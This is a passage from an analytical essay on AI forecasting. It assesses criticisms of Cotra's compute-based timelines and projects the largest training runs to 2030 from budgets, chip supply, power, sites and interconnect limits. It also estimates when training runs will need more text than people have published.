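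Crox's cost estimates may also be too low. In his central scenario, the leading models of 2027 are trained in data centres that cost about $10 billion. He later agreed with a commenter that the real ones would very likely cost more. He added that the prediction would be somewhat more accurate if a single run takes only about 5% of a developer's computing budget. But the developer's total computing costs would then be far higher than the training costs in the model. If a model includes only the cost of the run, the run can therefore appear affordable before any developer could pay for the research that leads up to it.

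### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, criticized Cotra's method in the 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the brain's computation can't be used to estimate how much compute AI will need, because the compute a task takes depends on the method. Evolution, a growing child and an engineer use different methods, so the compute one needs can't be inferred from what another uses. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant long before 2050.

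The evolution hypothesis is the easiest to criticize. Alexander notes that its total counts only nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber other animals. It also leaves out the animals' environment, which Cotra expected to take no more computation to simulate than their brains. But he argues that the extreme hypotheses cancel out, since the median barely moves if you keep only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. Critics of his review answered in 2026 that two bad estimates on opposite sides do not support the one in the middle. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is roughly right. Five independent factors that are each off by a factor of two typically give a product that is off by a factor of about 4.7. The method fails if one factor has no connection to reality, and averaging several such guesses doesn't help. The critics have the stronger argument, because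 the stable median shows only that Cotra's weights were balanced around one hypothesis.

There is little evidence about the hypotheses themselves. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a common estimate, does about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years. The simplest version of the lifetime hypothesis says that this much computation is enough to train a transformative model. It has failed, because training GPT-4 took more than ten times as much and GPT-4 was not transformative. Cotra had given the lifetime hypothesis only 5% weight.

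Alexander also considers the short horizon ruled out, because models can already do tasks that take people hours. In 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 16 hours or more. But Cotra's horizon is how long a model must act before it gets useful feedback in training, not how long a task takes a person. Language models get most of their training from predicting the next token, where the feedback is immediate. If such training produces models that can do hours-long tasks, then cheap short-horizon training achieves more than many people expected, which would be evidence for the short horizon rather than against it.

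Alexander concludes that no shift to new methods of the kind Yudkowsky expected had happened by 2026. The 2026 critics point to reasoning models, which compute at length before they answer. GPT-5 did better than its predecessors with less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the one before. The critics take this as a change in the relationship between training compute and performance that Cotra relied on. Others replied that long reasoning costs money at every use, so it soon costs more than hiring a person.

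Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning training was worth up to ten times the pretraining compute. At Cotra's rates, a tenfold gain brings the date forward by 2.6 years, much less than the 20 years between 2030 and 2050. Yudkowsky's broader argument has done better. He reasoned that AI would come before 2050 either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because people would look for better ones. Forecasters have since moved toward earlier dates, mostly for the first reason.

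### How much rested on a few trends

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the conclusion of Cotra's elaborate model mostly followed from its assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even an extremely expensive way of making AI becomes affordable. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on one paper about image classifiers.

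The hardware trend has mostly held. A 1.3x yearly gain in price-performance is at the low end of the measured range, although hardware renters got little or none of it in 2026. At Cotra's rates after 2025, that gain provides only about 31% of the growth in effective compute, so the forecast depends at least as much on spending and algorithms. Nostalgebraist was right about the algorithmic trend, but Cotra's error there made the forecast date too late, whereas a sceptic about continued progress would expect it to be too early.

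Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made a related criticism two years after the report. He argued that Cotra used a wide distribution for the amount of computing required, but single values for how fast computing gets cheaper and how fast algorithms improve. This made the final forecast too narrow, with less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those many forecasters now favour. If she had let algorithmic progress range from 1.2x to 3x a year, early dates would have had a noticeable share of the probability.

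Some readers suspect that Cotra started from her conclusion and would have adjusted other inputs if the algorithmic figure had been higher. Alexander doubts this because hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress existed in 2020. Other inputs did leave room for judgement, though, and Cotra's 2022 revision shortened her forecast without simply raising the algorithmic rate.

Forecasters could disagree more about the compute requirement than about any other input. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, changed only Cotra's distribution of requirements, using one he found more reasonable, and got a median of about 2030. Crox reached a similar year with faster growth and a requirement of his own. Their agreement is weak evidence, because no observation of an actual system supports either requirement. Cotra's accurate forecast of the largest run in 2025 does not support her requirement either,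 since a developer can know exactly how much compute it will have in 2030 without knowing what a model trained with it will be able to do.

Uncertainty about the compute requirement matters less when effective compute grows faster. If it grows 15x a year, each tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by about ten months, so an error of six orders of magnitude moves the date by about five years. If budgets stop growing and the only gains come from price-performance (1.4x a year) and algorithms (1.5x a year), the same error moves the date by nearly nineteen years.

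## How long can training compute outgrow hardware improvement?

Since 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year, while the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown only about 1.4x a year. Developers have made up most of the difference by spending more. They can continue only as long as they find more money each year and there are enough chips, electricity and network capacity to buy.

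### When budgets stop growing

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates how sharp the slowdown could be. Nesov compares training systems built two years apart and extends the series to 2028. His cost estimates include buildings and networks as well as chips, and he assumes training runs last 3.5 months at 40% utilisation.

| Year | Training system | Full cost | Speed, FLOP/s | Largest run, FLOP |
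|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s (GPT-4) | – | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s (Grok 3, GPT-4.5) | $4–5 billion | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells (OpenAI's Abilene site) | $22–28 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | projected | $140 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ |

From 2022 to 2026, the speed of these training systems grew about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year, while their cost grew 2.35x a year. If cost keeps growing at that rate, a system will cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. He doubts that anyone will pay $770 billion unless AI has become far more capable and profitable by then.

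Once budgets stop growing, only better price-performance can make the largest training systems faster. Their speed would have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4, or about 22 years, and arrive around 2050.

Nesov expected Abilene to have the speed of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026. That is close to Epoch AI's June 2026 projection that it would reach 1.0 million in November.

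Nesov's readers mostly questioned the 1.4x figure, arguing that chip sellers' profits would probably shrink in a slower market, so a dollar would buy more compute. Nesov replied that avoidable profit makes up at most about 60% of a system's full cost. Removing all of it would save less than three of the 22 years. If prices fell before 2029, the extra growth would come in the fast period and make the later slowdown look even sharper.

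One reader estimated the compute of the largest run from physical quantities instead of prices, by multiplying the speed of each square millimetre of silicon, the amount of silicon made into AI chips, and the share of those chips that the run uses. The reader expected these factors to grow 1.35x, 1.65x and 1.5x a year for the next few years, or 3.3x combined, which is close to Nesov's rate. In the long run, the share would stop growing and the other two would slow to 1.2x and 1.3x, or 1.56x combined, so the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Nesov accepted that something like this was plausible, since budgets that grow just 1.1x a year would bring his date forward to about 2045. Another reader pointed out that progress could also be slower, because if spending on chips levels off, chipmakers will spend less on research, and price-performance may improve by less than 1.4x a year.

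The slowdown would also be more gradual than in Nesov's calculation, which replaces one training system with the next, because old chips keep working after new ones arrive. If purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5x a year and spending then goes flat while chips still improve 1.4x a year, the installed total grows 1.8x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and about 1.5x in each of the next two. That is nearly 7x in four years, against 3.8x for a single system of fixed cost. A developer could use all these chips in its largest run, provided the old and new ones can work together.

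### Can budgets reach $140 billion, or $770 billion?

A $140 billion system written off over five years would cost $28 billion a year, which no longer looks extreme. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Most of that money pays for serving users and running experiments, but these totals show how much computing one laboratory can already afford.

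A $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year, over three times Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026. If a laboratory can spend a fifth of its revenue on such a system, it needs revenue of about $770 billion a year, roughly as much as the largest companies in the world. Anthropic could reach that by 2030 if its revenue doubled every year. Its revenue has recently grown much faster, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, but a few months of growth are a poor basis for a four-year projection.

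Laboratories mostly rent their computing, so someone else has to finance the buildings and chips. The main builders are the hyperscalers, which run enormous networks of data centres. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate. Since 2023, capital spending has grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, which put spending on course to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That date is sensitive to the starting point of the trend and varies widely by company. On these trends, Oracle's capital spending already exceeds its operating cash flow, while Microsoft's does not until 2028.

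The hyperscalers have started to raise outside money. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year (The Next Web, 2026). The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* describes an $85 billion share issue by Alphabet and bond sales by Amazon. FactSet (2026) finds the same turn to debt, new shares and leases across all five companies. They remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. Running out of free cash therefore doesn't force them to stop building, but further growth then depends on lenders and shareholders.

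Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Of that debt, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the debt. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

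Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for systems costing tens of billions of dollars. For larger ones, the guarantees help but are also a weakness, because they pass the risk to suppliers whose own income depends on AI spending. Google guarantees part of the rent on Anthropic's data centres, while its parent company is issuing shares to pay for its own data centres. A fall in demand would hurt both the borrower and the guarantor, and reduce the value of the machines at the same time.

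Forecasts for total spending already resemble Nesov's scenario. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The consensus forecast then rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stays at $1.1–1.2 trillion through 2030. At that level, a $770 billion system would cost about two-thirds of what all these companies together spend in a year. However, analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, so the flat forecast after 2027 may mostly reflect caution about distant years.

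The size of the economy is a stronger reason to expect a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI capital spending will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Four more years of 70% annual growth would bring it to about $8 trillion, or roughly a quarter of present US output. Spending on that scale would require AI to raise economic growth.

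### Chips and memory

More money buys more computing power only if factories can make the chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further within that period, but the evidence is weak, and the latest figures may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Google's chips showed no lull, as the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

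An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which places the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very short connections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes packaging as the first serious bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025. According to Epoch AI, packaging fell from 19% to 15% of spending on chip components by the end of 2025, and the 2026 shortage was mostly in memory.

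AI chips already take nearly all the supply of both, so making more of either requires new production lines. Processor production still has room for more AI chips, which took only about 12% of the most advanced output in 2025. If computing speed per area of silicon improves 1.35x a year, total growth of 2.5x a year requires 1.85x as much silicon each year. At that rate, AI chips would need the equivalent of half the 2025 output by late 2027 and all of it by late 2028. Factories will expand in the meantime, but makers of phones and PCs will not give up all their supply. One of Nesov's readers also expected processor factories to become a constraint around 2028.

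### One run's share of the world's computing

If the largest training runs grow 5x a year and the world's computing power grows 2.5x a year, the largest run's share of that power doubles every year. How long that can last depends on the starting share.

Buyers had acquired chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Allowing three months for installation, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running. The number running roughly tripled during the year, so it was about 9 million in the middle of 2025, when Grok 4 came out. A run of Grok 4's size, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, needs about 160,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation, or 1.8% of the world's AI computing over that period. The table extends the trends in run size and total AI computing from there.

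| Middle of | Largest run, FLOP | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | World total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.16 million | 9 million | 1.8% |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 0.8 million | 23 million | 3.5% |
| 2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 4 million | 58 million | 7% |
| 2028 | 6 × 10²⁸ | 20 million | 144 million | 14% |
| 2029 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 100 million | 360 million | 28% |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 510 million | 900 million | 57% |

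In 2031 a single run would need every AI chip in the world. The trend has to break well before that, because no developer controls more than a fraction of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading laboratories used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

- OpenAI: 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25–2.19 million)
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million)
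- Anthropic: 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million)
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million)
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI: 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million)

These add up to 6.1 million, about 38% of the computing then in operation. OpenAI alone had about 11%. The other 62% or so went to cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems such as those that choose advertisements and videos. Each leading laboratory can therefore grow faster than the world total for a while by taking over other users' share. In 2026, for example, Anthropic gained computing without any new chips by renting all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

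An example from Epoch AI shows how quickly leading AI companies could run out of room to increase their share of the world's computing power. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and grow 4x a year while the world total grows 3x, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could keep growing 4x a year only if total AI spending more than doubled every year, even with better chips.

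A single run reaches the limit sooner. Suppose one laboratory eventually holds 20% of the world's computing and puts half of it into one run for three months. That run can use 10% of the world total, a share the doubling trend reaches around the end of 2027. Putting nearly all of the laboratory's computing into the run gains only one more year. If the largest runs grow 4x a year, the low end of the usual range, instead of 5x, their share grows 1.6x a year and reaches 10% in early 2029. A longer run also delays the limit, because spreading the same work over 8.6 months instead of three requires only a third as many chips at once.

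### Users want the same chips

A lab that puts half its computing into one training run has to take much of it away from paying customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing for research and training and the rest to serve users. In 2024, a larger share went to research and training.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's chips could generate. It assumes that the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of all AI computing power, all run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The estimate is based on the arithmetic needed to read each request and the data that must move through memory to write the answer, both corrected for the efficiency measured in 111 real tests. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens, as in a long coding session.

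Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could easily meet it if requests were short, but not if most were long. The growth rates are more worrying, since serving capacity was growing about 3.4x a year and the number of tokens processed about 10x. The comparison is rough because neither the size of the models that processed those tokens nor the length of the requests is known. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) similarly reports that usage is growing faster than the cost of computing is falling, and that the industry cannot meet demand even with record spending.

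Capacity to run agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6x in a year, according to a November 2026 figure from Epoch AI, while raw computing power grew 2.6x. Each unit of computing power could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much of this work, with help from better software and memory.

At those rates, serving users can slow the growth of computing for training. Suppose a laboratory uses half its chips for serving and its total computing grows 4x in a year, as OpenAI's did in both 2024 and 2025. With the improvement in efficiency, half the chips can now handle about 7 times as many tokens as before. If users want 10 times as many, serving takes 70% of the computing, and the amount left for research and training grows 2.4x instead of 4x.

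The laboratory doesn't have to meet all that demand. It can raise prices, limit heavy users or move routine requests to smaller models. Anthropic, for example, has cut quotas at peak hours. Serving users competes with training for the chips available this year, but it also brings in revenue to buy more chips in later years. When factories can't expand supply quickly, the competition for chips is likely to have a stronger effect than the added revenue.

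### Power and the largest site

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the world's AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts, comparable with New York State. Epoch AI puts New York's peak demand at about 31 GW. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, and the company expects more than 10 GW in 2027.

Power needs grow more slowly than computing because newer chips do more work per watt. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single data centre has grown 2.3x a year, while the record for computing has grown 3.3x, so computing per watt at the largest sites has improved about 1.4x a year. At that rate, if world computing grows 2.5x a year, the power it needs grows 1.75x a year. Starting from about 30 GW in mid-2026, the total would reach nearly 300 GW in 2030, more than nine times New York's peak demand.

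Sites with enough power are hard to find, which encourages developers to build in several places. Anthropic's building programme uses five sites of between 168 and 430 megawatts. Each site needs a large grid connection, permits and equipment before it can be used, and several companies working in parallel can secure these faster than one. Scattered sites work well for serving users, since each can answer requests on its own, but training across them is harder because the chips must constantly exchange results.

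The size of the largest site therefore matters more to training than the world total. Epoch AI's estimate that the largest site grows 3.3x a year is based on only ten observations, several of them from the same sites as they expanded, and adding plausible errors to the data gives anything from 2.3x to 5.1x. In November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI had projected at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, it could do 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. The largest training run would use that much compute in the autumn of 2026 if growth from Grok 4 were 5x a year, so a single site could still keep up.

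Epoch AI expects nothing much larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion, the largest planned site in Epoch's data, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. A 90-day run there could reach 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the spring, but by then the 5x trend would reach nearly four times as much. Training for 8.6 months would make up most of the gap, and 8-bit arithmetic could double the speed. The developer could also train across several connected sites, though nobody is known to have done this for a record-size run.

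### Moving data between chips

Even within one site, adding chips eventually stops speeding up training. In each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of tokens, combine their results and update the parameters, and the next step cannot begin until they finish. When more chips share the work, each does a smaller piece of every calculation. The time spent on arithmetic falls faster than the time spent fetching and sending numbers, so beyond some number of chips, they spend most of their time waiting for data.

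This effect is the basis for Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that three-month training runs lose efficiency beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach that size in late 2027. The limit was lower for the H100 than for the older A100, because the H100's memory and connections had improved less than its arithmetic speed.

A harder limit comes from latency, the delay before a message from one chip reaches another. The estimate assumes a dense model with N parameters that trains on 20N tokens. With B tokens in each batch, training takes 20N ÷ B steps. In every step the chips exchange messages at least four times per layer of the network, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. The run fits into the available time only if

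(20N ÷ B) × 4 × layers × delay ≤ training time

With 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers, a delay of 9 microseconds and three months of training, a model can have at most about 400 trillion parameters. By the 6ND rule, training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. More chips can't raise this limit, because the steps have to run one after another.

Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but past a certain size, adding tokens to a batch improves the model less and less. Epoch AI assumed that the useful batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, which means efficiency falls at around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A study by Zhang and colleagues, published days before Epoch AI's, found faster growth. With that result, efficiency falls only at around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a hundred times as much compute. The lower limit also depends on a three-month run, dense models, and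 2024 hardware, so it is better seen as the point where developers must change how they train. A shortage of sites large enough for such runs looks like the more serious obstacle in 2027 and 2028.

### Projections for 2030

| Assumption | Largest run in mid-2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Runs keep growing 5x a year and take over half the world's AI computing | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |
| Nesov's growth continues and someone buys a $770 billion system | 6 × 10²⁹ |
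| Runs grow 4x a year and take about a fifth of the world's AI computing | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| The largest site keeps growing 3.3x a year and hosts the run | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Capital spending follows the consensus and a run takes a tenth of the world's AI computing | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Nesov's budgets stop growing in 2028 | 10²⁹ |
| A run's share of world computing stays at its 2025 level while the total grows 2.5x a year | 5 × 10²⁸ |

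The highest estimate is very unlikely because it requires more than half the world's computing for three months, which no developer could obtain. The single-site estimate needs nearly 30 GW in one place, about the peak electricity demand of New York State. If computing per dollar improves 1.4x a year, the consensus spending forecast implies a world total of about 390 million H100-equivalents in mid-2030, less than half of what the 2.5x trend gives. Using a tenth of that total for 90 days gives almost the same amount of training compute as Nesov's flat budgets. The two results agree partly because both assume that spending levels off before 2030.

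The most reasonable central guess for mid-2030 is a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times the size of Grok 4's. Reaching it would take average growth of 2.9x a year. Most of that growth would come before 2029, while laboratories can still increase their share of the world's chips. The rate would then fall towards 1.4–1.8x a year. One of Nesov's readers thought AI progress wouldn't slow visibly until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use much larger systems.

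Estimates several times higher become plausible if AI revenue keeps doubling each year, because lenders could then finance systems that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Builders would still have to order the factories, power connections and sites years before the revenue to pay for them arrived.

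## When will training runs need more text than exists?

A well-balanced training run needs about ten times as much text each time its compute grows 100-fold. People write new text far more slowly than developers have been adding compute, so the largest runs will eventually need more text than people have published.

### Splitting compute between parameters and tokens

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that the final prediction error roughly follows

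error = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

E is the error that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the extra error from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra error from training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs.

With a fixed budget, a developer has to trade one term against the other. Since compute is 6ND, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. That lowers the parameter term by α% and raises the token term by β%. The best split is where the two changes cancel out:

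α × A ÷ Nᵅ = β × B ÷ Dᵝ

If α and β are equal, N and D must grow in proportion to each other to keep the two sides equal. Their product is C ÷ 6, so each grows with the square root of compute. In general, the best N grows as C to the power β ÷ (α + β), and the best D as C to the power α ÷ (α + β).

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated these powers in three ways. Picking the best model at each level of compute from all their training curves gave 0.50 for both parameters and tokens. Training models of different sizes on each of nine fixed budgets gave 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. Fitting the formula gave 0.46 and 0.54, with an interval only a thousandth wide. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes that narrow interval. The difference between the estimates matters somewhat over long extrapolations. If compute grows 10,000-fold, the best amount of text grows 100-fold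 with a power of 0.50 and 145-fold with 0.54.

By the first method, a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. These ratios are the source of the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

### Why the earlier rule needed so little text

Kaplan and colleagues recommended stopping a run long before the model had learned all it could. With ten times the compute, they would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. If we scale up from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens this way, a run of Grok 4's size would need about 2 trillion tokens, compared with 41 trillion under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

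Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training schedule in the earlier experiments. Developers usually shrink a model's updates over the course of a run, and the model improves noticeably as the updates get small. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and measured the error partway through. The error was higher than it would have been in a shorter run with its own schedule, so training a model on less text looked worse than it was. Most of their models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) offers another explanation, that Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that turn words into numbers, which are a large share of a small model.

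To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better on 58 of 62 tasks in another collection. Some of the gain came from a better method of updating Chinchilla's parameters rather than from the new balance of parameters and text, and the test compared only two models at that scale. But later developers used far more tokens per parameter than Gopher, which had about one.

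### How much text people have published

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of public text written by people. They first estimated the number of pages in Google's index by searching for 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web pages and using the number of results to calculate the index's size. This gave about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

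They then adjusted for text quality and repeated training. Much web text is repetitive or badly written, and experiments with filters suggested that developers could use 10–40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making models much worse. A model can also train on the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that this helps at most as much as having 3 to 5 times as much text.

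Villalobos and colleagues (2024) arrive at an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion, so the 300 trillion is roughly 100 trillion different tokens, each counted about three times to allow for repetition. Assuming that a model reads the 300 trillion tokens five times would therefore count the repetition twice.

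Researchers forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They assumed that half of all good training data had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, so they estimated the stock at only 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Accounting for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. The forecast failed because developers learned to use text that had seemed useless, and they may do so again.

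Later figures vary with what they count as usable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, close to the abandoned estimate. This looks too low as a measure of what developers can train on, since Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* lists training corpora of 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both from 2025. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most open corpora, held about 240 trillion tokens before any filtering, according to Nesov, and 130 trillion according to Villalobos and colleagues. The largest disclosed corpus is therefore already about 40% of the 100 trillion different tokens that the stock estimate implies. The leading closed models may have used more, but their developers don't publish the figures.

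### When compute catches up with the stock

If a model trains on k tokens per parameter, it has D ÷ k parameters. Putting that into 6ND gives the compute at which a single run uses the whole stock:

C = 6 × D² ÷ k

For 300 trillion tokens and k = 20, C is 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 54 times the compute of Grok 4. Because the stock of text is nearly fixed, the waiting-time formula gives the date when training runs will reach C. If the largest runs grow 5x a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, they reach it in 2.5 years, at the end of 2027. If they grow only 1.4x a year, as fast as chips improve per dollar, they take almost 12 years.

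Villalobos and colleagues reached a similar date with two projections. One extends the growth of training corpora, which was 2.4x a year from 2010 to 2024. The other calculates corpus size from expected compute, using the 20-token rule. Averaging the two gives a median of 2028 for the year a run uses the full stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. They expect the stock to be about 400 trillion tokens by 2028 and the run to take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

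The growth rate of compute also determines how much an error in the estimated stock of text shifts the date. The interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, and training on 10 times as much text takes 100 times as much compute. If compute grows 5x a year, training runs reach the low end in the summer of 2026 and the high end in the middle of 2029, less than three years later. At 1.4x a year, the gap is almost 14 years.

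### Higher ratios of text to parameters

The 20-token rule gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of training compute, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only in this sense. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, so a developer with many users may accept a model slightly worse than the same training budget could have produced. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter. According to Fortune (2024), the amount of training text grew about 2.5x a year while compute grew 4x. If the ratio of tokens to parameters had stayed constant, text would have grown only 2x a year, so the ratio rose by about 1.6x a year.

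For the largest models, Villalobos and colleagues think five times the optimal ratio is a reasonable choice. The stock would then run out about a year earlier, at 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers are less likely to choose very high ratios for such models because training them on each extra token takes a lot of compute.

Mixture-of-experts models raise the ratio for a different reason. They use compute only for their active parameters, so a given budget covers more tokens. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained many such models on fixed compute budgets while varying sparsity, the share of the model that is inactive. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones, trained on more text, and had a lower prediction error. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in its own runs at all five compute budgets.

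Nesov estimates from the results of Abnar and colleagues that a model with one in 8 of its experts active needs about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and a model with one in 32 active needs about 6 times as many. For the dense model, he uses 40 tokens per parameter instead of 20, because Meta found 40 to be optimal for its largest Llama 3 model. That gives 120 tokens per active parameter for the first sparse model and 240 for the second.

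The table shows how the date depends on these ratios, assuming a stock of 300 trillion tokens and training compute that grows from Grok 4's level. The middle growth rate, 2.9x a year, is the average rate that would bring the largest run to 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2030.

| Tokens per active parameter | Compute that uses the stock, FLOP | Date at 5x a year | At 2.9x | At 1.4x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (dense, Hoffmann and colleagues) | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | end of 2027 | spring 2029 | 2037 |
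| 40 (dense, Llama 3) | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | mid-2027 | summer 2028 | 2035 |
| 120 (one in 8 active) | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | late 2026 | mid-2027 | 2032 |
| 240 (one in 32 active) | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | mid-2026 | late 2026 | end of 2029 |

By the last row, a developer of very sparse models at the frontier may already be short of text. But 240 is a rough guess. Abnar and colleagues experimented with budgets around 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute of the runs in question, and Nesov's multiplication assumes that sparsity has the same effect on any corpus. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) offers weak support. Its mixture-of-experts models with 10 million and 20 million active parameters did worse than dense models at 20 tokens per parameter, but the smaller ones did better at 400 and the larger ones at 100. The paper's explanation is that these tiny models needed more compute, which the extra tokens also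 provided.

A developer who runs short of text can also choose a less sparse model, which saves less compute but needs less text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that repeated data harms sparse models more than dense ones. Abnar and colleagues also found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser models with the same prediction error. The lower rows of the table therefore show where very sparse models lose some of their advantage, but developers can still scale up denser ones for a while.

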